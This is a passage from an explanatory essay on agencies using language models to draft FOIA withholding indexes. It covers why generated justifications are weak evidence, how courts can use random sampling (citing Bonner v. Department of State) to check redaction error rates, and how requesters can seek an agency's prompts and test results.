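A language model could do much of the clerical work on an index, such as listing each record's date, author and recipients, identifying the withheld passage and drafting a neutral description of it. An official would still have to supply any facts that are not in the record and swear to the statement. A judge could not assess whether the exemption applies if told only that software had labelled the record deliberative.

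A generated reason is useful as a draft for someone to check, but it has little value as evidence because a model can write a plausible reason for the wrong label. A model could also write 3,000 slightly different versions of the kind of boilerplate that Millett rejected in the FBI case, which a judge might find harder to recognise than one sentence pasted 3,000 times.

An agency can't justify a particular redaction by citing the software's overall error rate, since a passage is not exempt just because the software is right 95% of the time. The error rate is more relevant when there are too many records for the court to read. Courts have sometimes let agencies justify a large set of withholdings through a representative sample. In *Bonner v. Department of State* (1991), the D.C. Circuit accepted this method and treated wrongly withheld documents in the sample as a reason to question the agency's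 other withholdings.

Suppose an agency has withheld 4,000 passages as deliberative. A judge reads a random sample of 100 and finds that 12 are not exempt. The true error rate is probably between 7% and 20%, which would mean the agency wrongly withheld between 280 and 790 passages. The judge could reasonably order it to review all 4,000 again. If the agency had already done its own blind review, it would have known about the problem before the judge.

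An agency's prompts, test results and contracts for the software are usually agency records, so anyone can request them under FOIA without waiting for a lawsuit, although the agency may claim exemptions for some of them. For the health department's pilot, a requester could start by asking how "error" was defined in its standard of less than 5% and how many pages staff reviewed by hand.
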